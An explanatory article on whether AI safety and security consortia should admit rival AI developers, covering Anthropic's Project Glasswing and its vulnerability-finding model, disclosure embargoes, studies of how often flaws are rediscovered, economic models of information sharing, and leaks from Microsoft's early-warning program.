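# Admitting or excluding competitors in AI safety and security consortia

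## What shared security programs do and how a developer comes to be outside one

AI safety and security consortia are standing arrangements in which organizations share tools, information or rules. AI developers, software companies and governments have set up several since 2023, some to find flaws in software, others to exchange warnings about AI models or to write standards. The members often compete with one another. Most of these consortia lack at least one frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. People in the field disagree about how much that matters.

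On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that its new model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It withheld the model from the public but gave about 50 organizations access so that they could repair important software before other companies' models caught up. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, lists Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google among the partners, although Google trains competing models. It does not list OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and competes with Anthropic just as directly. Whether OpenAI's absence left flaws unfound or systems exposed depends on what happens to a flaw after it is found.

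### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview found one that had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls and other critical equipment. Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could have crashed it remotely. Until its discovery, the flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the software's makers did not know about it and had no fix.

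The Anthropic researchers who ran the search describe it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They put the program and its source code on a machine with no internet access, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security vulnerability, and let it read the code, guess at vulnerabilities and run the program to test its guesses. Each copy of the model started from a different file. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

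The next step is triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is. The researchers had a fresh copy of the model check each finding, then sent the most severe ones to professional human reviewers. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the first 198 reports. The results were weaker in a larger sample. By the May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating.

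The next step is coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to the people who can fix it and publishing it after an agreed time. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a disclosure coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, places triage after this report and assigns it to the software's maker or a coordinator. Anthropic does most of the triage before reporting. Maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse), were already getting a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down despite this triage.

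The period in which only selected parties know of a vulnerability is the embargo. By convention it lasts 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. It can fail in two ways, both of which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partner agencies point out in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). One is rediscovery, the finding of the same vulnerability by a second, independent party, who may be an attacker. The other is a leak, and here the number of people in on the secret matters. If each of *n* parties leaks with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* works this through for *p* = 1 in 1,000, an illustrative figure, since the real one is hard to measure:

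- With 10 parties, the chance of a leak is about 1%.
- With 100 parties, it is about 10%.
- With 1,000 parties, it is about 63%.

A thousand is a realistic number. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors when a flaw in the logging component Log4j came to light in 2021. Under the same assumption, the chance for that many vendors is about 81%.

During the embargo, the maintainers write a patch, or corrected version of the code. This took two weeks on average for serious flaws found with Mythos Preview. The flaw is then published, usually in an advisory with a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, a public catalog that gives defenders a common way to refer to each flaw. AI developers have had a small part in running that catalog. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose branch at CISA manages vulnerability disclosures, said in April 2026 that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "should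 be better represented", as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

Few findings had reached that stage by May. The table tracks the serious flaws that Anthropic found in its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | High- or critical-severity findings |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
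| Checked by reviewers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |
| Announced in a public advisory | 65 |

The rows are not strictly successive stages, because about 175 of the 530 reports went out unchecked at the maintainers' request. Many reports were also recent, so more patches were on the way. Still, Anthropic concluded that progress was no longer limited by finding flaws but by verifying, disclosing and patching them. If that is right, an absent company's most useful contribution might have been its engineers' time, more than another model to search with.

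A lot of the harm happens at the last step, installation. A patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, and they can then target everyone who has not yet installed it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI shortens the attackers' work (an "N-day" is a flaw that is already public but not yet patched everywhere). In 2017 the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In a test on the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, the AI model Mythos Preview took just under an hour to turn a patch into its first working attack. Windows Autopatch, a fairly fast update service, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet. A company outside the embargo may first hear of a flaw when the attackers do, and then has to fix it before they attack.

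### Why one skill serves both sides

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to attack software. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the improvements that made the model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. This is not very surprising, because the model has to make a program fail on demand to show that a flaw is real. A reliable way to do that is the start of an attack, even if a defender stops there and reports the flaw.

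Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. It turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input to see what breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them heavily. The researchers concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release the models carelessly. That risk is the reason for restricting access, and someone then has to decide who gets it.

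### Four kinds of consortium

An outside developer is a frontier developer that does not belong to a given consortium, whether by its own choice or not. What it misses depends on what the members share.

Some shared security programs are access programs, in which one developer gives selected organizations use of a restricted AI model, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. The developer sets the terms of use. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told the journalist Alex Heath's outlet Sources that participants could use Mythos only for security work and not for developing products, according to DigitalToday. A frontier developer left out of an access program can still search its own code for security flaws with its own model, if that model is good enough.

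Information is harder to replace, because a company cannot learn from in-house work what happened at a competitor last week. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, share information about ways around their models' safeguards, threats to the models and dangerous capabilities.

Members of a joint response team pool their labor. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, launched Akrites, through which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others handle flaws in widely used open-source code together. The foundation acts as a neutral host, meaning that it runs the consortium and does not compete with its members. Participants take in reports, remove duplicates and validate the rest, fix the flaws, and synchronize disclosure, according to a post in a mailing-list archive kept by Openwall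 (2026). In July the US government opened a similar program, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, where engineers from government and industry sort and fix flaws that AI has found. A developer that stays out of such a team can still report flaws to maintainers, but its reports arrive separately and may cover flaws that the team is already fixing.

Finally, members may agree on rules, such as technical standards or audit procedures. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and more than 30 other companies formed in July 2026, plans standards for audits and identity verification, according to Tom's Hardware. An outside developer has no vote on the rules and no duty to follow them. The alliance also distributes security tools, and other consortia combine functions too, so one program may share more than one of these four things.

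### Three ways of being outside

A developer may be outside a consortium because it was not invited. Organizations joined Anthropic's program by invitation, and the company invited about 150 more after the launch, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Madhavi Singh, writing on competition law in *ProMarket*, pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were missing. Singh presumed that Anthropic did not count them as operators of critical internet infrastructure, but found no explanation of how it decided which companies qualified. Graham said he would welcome OpenAI "in principle", but that does not show whether anyone had asked OpenAI to join before the launch.

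Other consortia publish criteria, and a developer may fail to meet them. For example, the Zephyr Project maintains an open-source operating system and sends early warnings of vulnerabilities to companies that build on it. A company qualifies if it has a public product based on Zephyr, a monitored security address, and a contact who answers within a week, and if it is willing to accept the embargo. The project removes members that stop meeting these conditions. Any company can read the criteria and see what it would have to change. Criteria can also be used to exclude a particular competitor, since whoever writes them can choose a condition that the competitor is bound to fail.

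A developer may also decline to join. Callahan, in *Nvidia’s Open Secure AI Alliance Has 37 Members*, wrote that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had declined to join that alliance. This is a commentator's description, though, and the membership list would look the same if Nvidia had never asked them.

The remedy depends on which of the three applies. If the developer was never invited, the consortium can invite it. If the developer did not meet a criterion, the consortium can lower the criterion or the developer can work to meet it. If the developer declined to join, the consortium can only make membership more attractive. The law also treats these cases differently. Competition law may forbid a group boycott, which is an agreement among firms not to deal with a competitor, but a competitor that turned down an invitation has not been boycotted.

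### What an outside developer loses and what it withholds

People arguing about companies outside a shared security program tend to conflate two losses. The outside developer misses protection for its own systems, and everyone else misses the help it would have given in protecting theirs.

Singh complained that Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while the makers of competing products could not, and that those competitors might be easier targets once the model became public. Outsiders lose the most protection for code that only they can see, since no member will find flaws there. The loss is smaller for shared code, where outsiders mainly lose time. When the OpenBSD maintainers fixed their 27-year-old flaw, every user of OpenBSD could install the patch, including those outside Anthropic's program. When Akrites launched, Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype said that thousands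 of organizations can depend on one vulnerable component, so a single fix at the source reduces the risk for all of them.

A small software company outside a consortium may be badly exposed but have little to offer the members. A frontier developer is likely to be less exposed, because it can examine its own systems with its own models, but it may be withholding findings, engineers or warnings that nobody else has. If it reports flaws directly to maintainers, the members lose less than its absence from the membership list would suggest.

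### The arguments in brief

For admitting competitors:

- Another developer brings a different model and more engineers, and may find flaws that the members missed.
- Companies share suppliers, networks and code, so attackers can reach protected firms through an unprotected one.
- Working together saves duplicated effort, such as the repeated reports and conflicting patches that the Linux Foundation wants Akrites to prevent.
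- A consortium that takes in competitors has more legitimacy than a private club of large firms, which Singh warns could become a front for a cartel.

For excluding them:

- Every additional party to an embargo is another possible leak.
- Members speak less candidly in front of a competitor; the Frontier Model Forum holds, in Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), that sharing loses its value quickly when participants fear a competitive disadvantage.
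- Smaller groups decide faster, because coordination gets rapidly more complex as parties join, as CERT/CC observes.
- A restricted model or a confidential warning could help a rival build its products, or help an adversary attack.

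## How to estimate what a missing member costs

When a developer stays out of a shared search for flaws, the members lose only the flaws that they would not have found themselves. A simple model helps to estimate that loss. Suppose a piece of software contains *N* flaws, and developer *i* finds each one with probability *pᵢ*, independently of the other developers. A given flaw escapes everyone with probability ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), which is each developer's chance of missing it, multiplied together. On average the group therefore finds

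*N*[1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)]

flaws, and a newcomer can add only to the rest.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which developer A finds 600 and developer B finds 500. If they search independently, B finds half of the 400 flaws that A missed. Those 200 bring the total found to 800, and B's other 300 findings are duplicates.

If the two developers tend to find the same flaws, and 450 of B's findings overlap with A's, they find 650 together and B adds only 50. B is as good at finding flaws as before, but leaving it out would now mean missing only a quarter as many. B could add as few as 0, if A had found all the same flaws, or as many as 400, if B had found everything that A missed. B's own score is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws would be missed without it.

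B's contribution also shrinks as the group grows. If five developers each find half the flaws independently, they miss about 31 of the 1,000, and an equally good sixth would find about 16 of those.

In practice nobody knows *N*, but it can be estimated the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch fish twice, count how many turn up both times, and divide the product of the two catches by that overlap. If two developers search independently and find 600 and 500 flaws, with 300 in common, the estimate is 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000, which is correct. If they have the same blind spots and the overlap is 450, the estimate is only 667. They would then conclude that their 650 distinct findings were nearly all the flaws, when 350 remained.

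### How often people found the same flaw

Research on overlap began with a dispute about whether looking for flaws is worthwhile. In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that software has so many flaws that a defender and an attacker will rarely find the same one. If so, patching does little good, and it reveals flaws to attackers. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, checked this against Microsoft's security bulletins. Some bulletins credited two or three people with finding the same flaw independently, and Ozment concluded that rediscovery was too common to ignore.

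Two larger studies came out in 2017 and disagreed. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained a list of about 200 exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) from a private group of researchers and checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had found and made public. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports in the bug records of four widely used programs.

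| Study | Flaws | Period | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | Until the patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | About 200 in a private collection, 2002–2016 | 90 days | 0.9% |
| | | One year | 5.8% |
| | | 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in the Chrome browser | Until the patch | 10.8% |
| | 472 in the Firefox browser | Until the patch | 14.0% |
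| | 352 in the Android operating system | Until the patch | 21.9% |
| | 57 in the encryption library OpenSSL | Until the patch | 3.5% |

Some of these numbers are shaky. Herr and colleagues had to lower their Chrome and Firefox rates by about 3 percentage points, partly because they had counted duplicates that Google's automatic testing system produced by itself. Their OpenSSL rate is probably too low, because OpenSSL's records list only one finder for Heartbleed, a flaw that two teams found within days of each other in 2014.

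The two 2017 studies also addressed different questions. The private group collected flaws for use in attacks, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws and use different techniques than people who report what they find. Herr and colleagues accept that the data differ, but they still reject a rate below 1% after 90 days. Their own rates at three months were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. Ablon also cautioned, according to CyberScoop, that she and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only if it became public. Another government could have been using the same flaws in secret.

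Consortium members normally report what they find, so the data from Herr and colleagues fit better. On those figures, most flaws had only one finder before the patch, and an extra searcher would have added mostly new ones. But a low rate of shared findings may only mean that each searcher had found a small part of a large pool of flaws. Two developers who each find 10% of the flaws independently will share only 10% of their findings, but if each finds 60%, they will share 60% without having become more alike. AI models find far more flaws than people did in 2017, so the old rates are a poor guide to the overlap today.

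### How often AI models find the same flaw

Early in 2026, Linux developers noticed that different people were reporting the same security bugs. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's private security list, wrote in a comment reposted by Willison (2026) that this now happened every day and had never happened before. He said the list received between five and ten reports a day, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public, on the grounds that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day, so an embargo would protect nobody.

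This shows that AI users duplicate each other's work. It is weaker evidence that rival developers do, because Torvalds blamed the duplication on people using the same tools, and two people running one model are more like a single developer searching twice.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) compared 24 models from different developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies. Each model searched the same commercial-grade code twice, and the code's flaws were not yet public. Removing duplicates and false reports left 265 security flaws. The best model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.AI, found 160, so the others together added 105. However, only 38 flaws were found by just one model, so leaving out one of the 24 models would have lost 1.6 flaws on average, less than 1% of the total.

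A missing member that makes almost no difference in a consortium with twenty capable models could cause a large loss in one with only one or two. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 95 of the flaws in an average run, and Anthropic's Opus 5 found about 77. If the two searched independently, Opus 5 would add about 49 to Sol's total, but it would add fewer if they tend to find the same flaws.

Some of the 38 unique findings were probably unique only by chance. An average run recovered only 68% to 91% of what the same model found in two runs, so other models might have found some of those flaws with more runs. It is therefore unclear whether a consortium needs a competitor's model or could just run its own again.

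In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) compared running one model several times with running several models once each. They tested ten small models on 95 flaws that an AI system from their own company, AISLE, had found earlier, and they told each model which files to examine. Four runs of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 flaws. One run each of the four best models, which came from three developers, found 68 on average, only about three more.

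The searches were also far from independent. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, and all ten missed 11 others. If they had searched independently with the same hit rates, those numbers would have averaged about 0.2 and 0.03. The nine weaker models together found 19 of the 30 flaws that the best one missed, while independent searches would have found practically all 30. Nine of the 11 flaws that all ten missed were in programs written in C, such as OpenSSL and the download tool curl. This is a problem for consortia because a lot of critical infrastructure runs on code like that, and another similar model would not have helped.

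Older models also overlapped. *QuiLL* (2025) found that models from several developers correctly explained largely the same published flaws. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found a similar overlap in fixing flaws. Of the 56 flaws that 14 models tried to patch, only two were patched by exactly one model.

These tests may exaggerate the overlap between companies. Both 2026 studies gave every model the same instructions and search steps, whereas a rival developer would use its own. Such differences affect which flaws models find. When Galea Curmi and Wilde gave models a map of which functions call which, the models found fewer passwords left in log files and more flaws that let an attacker send requests through the server. The AISLE test is also biased because it contains only flaws that an AI system had already found.

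In the invented example, an overlap of 450 seems more realistic than the 300 expected if the two searches were independent, although nobody has measured the overlap between what the strongest models of two rival developers find. A consortium could measure it by asking an outside developer to search the same code and comparing the two lists of findings.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) ties the value of a report to the chance that attackers would have exploited the flaw before another defender reported it. If A finds a flaw a month after B would have reported it, B's absence adds a month of exposure, but it adds none if A finds the flaw the same day B would have, as often happens with Linux.

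### When patching is the limit

The model so far counts every flaw the developers find as fixed. If maintainers can patch only *K* flaws in the period, the number fixed is *K* or the number found, whichever is smaller. If *K* is 300 in the invented example, A's 600 findings already exceed what maintainers can patch, so B adds nothing to the number fixed, whether it overlaps with A on 300 flaws or on 450. Project Glasswing seemed to be in roughly this position in May, when Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws and maintainers had patched 75.

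B could still change which flaws the maintainers fix first. If two developers found a flaw independently, an attacker can probably find it too. Herr and colleagues make a similar argument about whole programs. They argue that if two flaws are equally severe, a company should first patch the one in the software where rediscovery is more common. With B's list, the maintainers could pick their 300 from the 450 flaws that both developers found. These duplicates count for nothing in the discovery formula, but they would then be B's most useful contribution.

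B may also change *K*. If B lends engineers who can patch another 100 flaws, the number fixed rises from 300 to 400. But if B searches on its own and reports its findings separately, the maintainers have to sort out up to 450 duplicates. If each duplicate takes a tenth as much work as a patch, 450 duplicates take as much work as 45 patches, and the number fixed falls to 255.

False reports use up time in the same way. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, 5.5% of the most accurate model's security reports were false or could not be confirmed by reviewers, compared with 34.5% of the least accurate model's. According to the Linux kernel documentation, maintainers sometimes have to ignore AI-assisted reports because of their poor quality. An outside developer that searches hard and reports separately could therefore cause fewer flaws to be fixed than if it did not search at all. If it joined, the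 members could remove duplicates before sending reports to the maintainers.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Consortium members do more than search for flaws, and the effect of excluding one depends on how their efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. Whether the island floods depends on the lowest wall, the weakest link. Hirshleifer contrasted this with a ring of missile defenses firing at a single incoming missile, where only the best shot matters. In the more familiar case, everyone's contributions add up to a total. The economist Hal Varian applied all three cases to computer systems in 2004.

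| Security depends on | Example | Leaving out a strong developer | Leaving out a careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Searching shared code for flaws | Loses whatever it would have added | Loses a little, or gains if its bad reports waste more time than its good ones save |
| The weakest member | Keeping an embargo secret | Makes little difference | Lowers the risk of a leak |
| The best member | Finding one very well-hidden flaw | Lowers security to the level of the next-best member | Costs nothing |

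The case for excluding a careless developer is strongest when security depends on the weakest member, but it holds only if exclusion stops that developer from weakening everyone else's security. Exclusion can protect shared secrets, because a company can't leak what it never learns. But if the developer sells a model that helps attackers, they can use it whether or not the developer belongs to the consortium. Exclusion may even make things worse in that case, because the consortium was the other members' best chance of getting the developer to be more careful.

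Varian also worked out how much effort each party would choose to make, given how much it benefits from a secure system relative to the cost of its effort. Under total effort or best shot, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does the work and the others benefit without contributing. Under weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains from making more effort than that party. Adding members therefore tends to make a total-effort system more secure and a weakest-link system less secure.

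Varian's model does not describe AI developers very well. Anthropic, Google and AISLE have all searched code they do not own, whereas the model predicts that one developer would search open-source code while the others waited, because its parties want only a reliable system and would be happy for someone else to provide it. A likely reason for the extra searching is that finding a famous flaw is good advertising for a company that sells AI models. Rivalry can therefore produce more searching than the model predicts, but it also gives each company a reason to search separately and take the credit.

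### Whether members will share

Admitting a competitor achieves little if it keeps its findings to itself. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modeled two firms that each spend money on security and share some of what they learn. In an invented example based on a simplified version of their model, each firm wants 100 units of protection. It gets one unit for each unit it spends and, if its partner shares, half a unit for each unit the partner spends.

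- If neither firm shares, each spends 100.
- If both share, each spends about 67 and gets the other 33 from its partner.
- If A stops sharing while B continues, B has to spend 100. A gets 50 of its protection from B and spends only 50.

A saves 17 by not sharing, and B has the same incentive. If neither shares, each spends 100 again. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn found the same pattern in their more general model. Sharing leads firms to spend less on security, and they can reach the same level of protection more cheaply. Their actual protection may rise or fall, depending on how well the spending works. Without an incentive to keep sharing, however, each firm tries to free-ride, and together they invest too little.

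In the model, firms don't compete for customers, so A loses nothing when B becomes safer. Each firm also receives only what its partner chooses to pass on. That is about right for confidential warnings, which a consortium can withhold to punish a free rider. It is wrong for flaws in open-source code, because everyone can install the patch. A company expelled from a consortium that finds such flaws can therefore keep free-riding.

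Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose added competition in 2005. In their model, two firms sell similar products, decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Customers prefer the safer product. Sharing helps both firms prevent breaches, but shared information may leak and damage a firm's reputation. Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing and spending reinforce each other, whereas in the earlier model sharing led firms to spend less. They also found that sharing is worth more to larger firms and, more surprisingly, to firms whose products are closer substitutes. Firms with similar products normally have to undercut each other. When both products become safer, customers will pay more for either one, so the firms have less need to cut prices, which benefits them but not necessarily their customers.

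If Gal-Or and Ghose's result carried over to AI, close competitors such as Anthropic and OpenAI would have the most to gain from sharing. The Frontier Model Forum, however, holds that fear of competitors undermines sharing. The disagreement probably comes from what the members share. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that shared information helps a rival prevent breaches but does not help it build a better product. That is true of a report of a flaw in OpenSSL, but a rival with access to a restricted model could use it to develop its own models, which is presumably why Anthropic allowed participants to use Mythos only for security work. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that the two firms compete on price, while frontier developers compete largely on what their models can do. Their analysis therefore supports exchanging bug reports with a close rival more strongly than it supports giving that rival access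 to a restricted model.

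## Two earlier tests: Microsoft's early-warning program and the Meltdown embargo

Since 2008, Microsoft has shared details of unpatched flaws with companies that sell antivirus software and other security products, including competitors such as CrowdStrike and Bitdefender, through its Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Microsoft has confirmed one leak by a member and investigated two more suspected leaks. In 2017, by contrast, Intel and a few other large companies told very few others about Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the processors of most computers. Some of the people who had to repair or protect systems learned of the flaws only days before the public did, or from the press.

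### What members of Microsoft's program receive

Microsoft publishes most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. *Inside the MAPP program* (Van Horenbeeck, 2012) describes how attackers and security companies used to race to take these patches apart. The security companies wanted to write signatures, patterns that let their products recognize and block an attack, and they usually finished hours or days after the patch came out. When Microsoft gives them details in advance, they usually have the signatures ready the day the patch comes out. This matters most for customers who test patches before installing them and so stay exposed for longer.

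Members receive a technical description of each flaw, instructions for recognizing an attack, and sometimes a proof of concept, which is a file or piece of code that triggers the flaw. Members use the proof of concept to test their detection signatures, but it is also the riskiest thing Microsoft sends them, because an attacker can adapt it.

Microsoft admits companies to its early-warning program if their products actively protect its customers, they write their own signatures and they can show that they keep data secret. It rejects anyone who sells attack tools, even for legitimate testing. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and must tell Microsoft about any duty they have to report vulnerabilities to third parties. After each release, they must send Microsoft two reports, one on how useful the information was and one on the protections they built. Members that don't meet these requirements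 risk suspension, which is one way to address the free-riding that Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn predicted.

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, without proof-of-concept code | Companies subject to mandatory reporting laws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | New members with no such obligation |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data and have no such obligation |
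| Validate | Varies | Trusted members that Microsoft invites to test its guidance |

Microsoft added the lowest tier only after the third incident described below. Before that, it gave every new member 24 hours' notice.

### The 2012 leak

In May 2011 the researcher Luigi Auriemma found a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling one computer from another. Auriemma submitted it to the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for flaws, and the initiative passed it to Microsoft that August. Microsoft wrote a proof of concept in November, according to a statement by Auriemma that the SANS Internet Storm Center (2012) reproduced.

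Microsoft published the patch on March 13, 2012. Within two days, code that exploited the flaw was on a Chinese website. Auriemma recognized that the code contained the data packet from the original report. It also contained the text "MSRC11678", a Microsoft case number, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft blames security info-sharing program for attack code leak*. Microsoft acknowledged that the code appeared to match what members had received (Wee 2012, *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*). In May, the company announced that it had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from the program for breaching its non-disclosure agreement (Wee 2012, *MAPP Update*).

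This is the only one of the three incidents in which Microsoft has named a culprit. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* described the leak as the first in the program's history and reported that DPTech's motive remained unknown. Microsoft did not explain how it had traced the leak to DPTech, and the case number proved only that the code had come through Microsoft.

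The damage was probably small, because the code appeared after the patch and could crash computers but not let an attacker take them over. The main harm was that customers had less time to install the patch. eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* noted that Microsoft tightened its controls for the May release but gave no details.

### Suspicions in 2021 and 2025

In 2021, attackers exploited Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, before Microsoft released a patch. DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security company, found the most important flaw in December 2020 and sent Microsoft a working exploit on January 5, according to its *ProxyLogon* (2021). The first known attack using the flaw took place on January 3, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. No member of Microsoft's early-warning program could have caused that attack,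 because DEVCORE had not yet told Microsoft about the flaw.

A much larger wave of attacks began at the end of February. Microsoft had told its top tier of members about the flaw around February 18, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. Attackers broke into tens of thousands of systems, and Microsoft brought the patch forward from March 9 to March 2. The security company ESET found in *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021) that at least four hacking groups probably had a working exploit before the patch came out.

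There are three reasons to suspect a member. The wave started days after the warning. Some of the attackers' tools resembled the proof of concept Microsoft had sent out, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Investigates Whether Leaked ‘Proof of Concept’ Attack Code Contributed to Exchange*. Some of the malicious programs left on victims' servers also used the password "orange", as did DEVCORE's exploit, whose author goes by the name Orange Tsai.

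These clues make a leak of DEVCORE's code likely, but they don't show who leaked it. DEVCORE, Microsoft and some members had information that could have helped the attackers. TechTarget's *Timeline of Microsoft Exchange Server attacks raises questions* reports that DEVCORE searched its own systems and found no sign of a breach, and that Microsoft said it had seen no indication of a leak on its side. Neither search was independent. Bloomberg's sources said the inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies, but Microsoft has not publicly blamed anyone.

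The 2025 case was similar and involved flaws in SharePoint, which organizations use to store and share documents. Microsoft notified members of the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that attackers were trying to exploit the flaws by July 7, the day before the patch, and that they included two groups that Microsoft links to the Chinese state. The patch was incomplete, and Microsoft had to issue new ones later in July. ProPublica reported that the victims included the US agency that looks after nuclear weapons.

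Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which by then belonged to the member company Trend Micro, calling misuse by a member "the likeliest scenario". Childs knew the program from the inside, but the case for misuse rests mostly on timing, and attackers could have learned of the flaw in other ways. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a public hacking contest in May, so attackers knew there was something to look for. ProPublica also found that an engineering team in China maintained SharePoint, though it showed no link between that team and the attacks. Beijing denied involvement. In August Microsoft declined to give the status of its investigation.

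### China's reporting rule and Microsoft's response

Since September 1, 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that provide network products to report any flaw in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, can see these reports, according to research by the consultant Dakota Cary described in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Microsoft noted in 2022 that Chinese attackers had used more zero-days after the rule took effect.

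The two-day duty covers flaws in a company's own products, and the regulations only encourage companies to report flaws in other companies' software. It is therefore unclear whether a Chinese antivirus company that learned of a SharePoint flaw from Microsoft would have to pass it on. In practice, the government seems to expect more than the regulations require. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba found the Log4j flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

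Vulnerabilities may also reach the Chinese government by a less formal route. Twelve of the 19 Chinese companies in Microsoft's program were publicly listed as "technical support units" for a Chinese government vulnerability database, according to The Wire China. Companies in that role are expected to supply vulnerabilities to the state, but the listing does not show that any of them passed on those they received from Microsoft.

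The first two incidents happened before the rule took effect, so it cannot explain them. The question also arises in countries other than China. A former member told Bloomberg that many companies in the program presumably had informal ties to their own governments, and that those governments might see Microsoft's warnings fairly often.

Microsoft cut back its Chinese members' access in July 2025. A spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) that the limits apply in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that these members would no longer get proof-of-concept code, only a general description at the same time as the patch. The current rules are slightly more generous, giving them six hours' notice.

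Because the rule depends on a company's legal obligations, Microsoft did not need to prove who had leaked. But the rule treats every company in the country alike, including any that kept the secret.

Microsoft could have expelled all the Chinese companies from the program, but members also supply information. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told Bloomberg that Microsoft used the program to its own advantage, and that removing members from countries at odds with the United States would hamper Microsoft's own intelligence work. Microsoft had already lost a major contributor in 2020, when it removed the Chinese company Qihoo 360 after the US government placed export controls on it. A year earlier, Microsoft had named Qihoo one of its top three contributors. Microsoft also had a commercial reason for caution, since it made about 2% of its sales in China.

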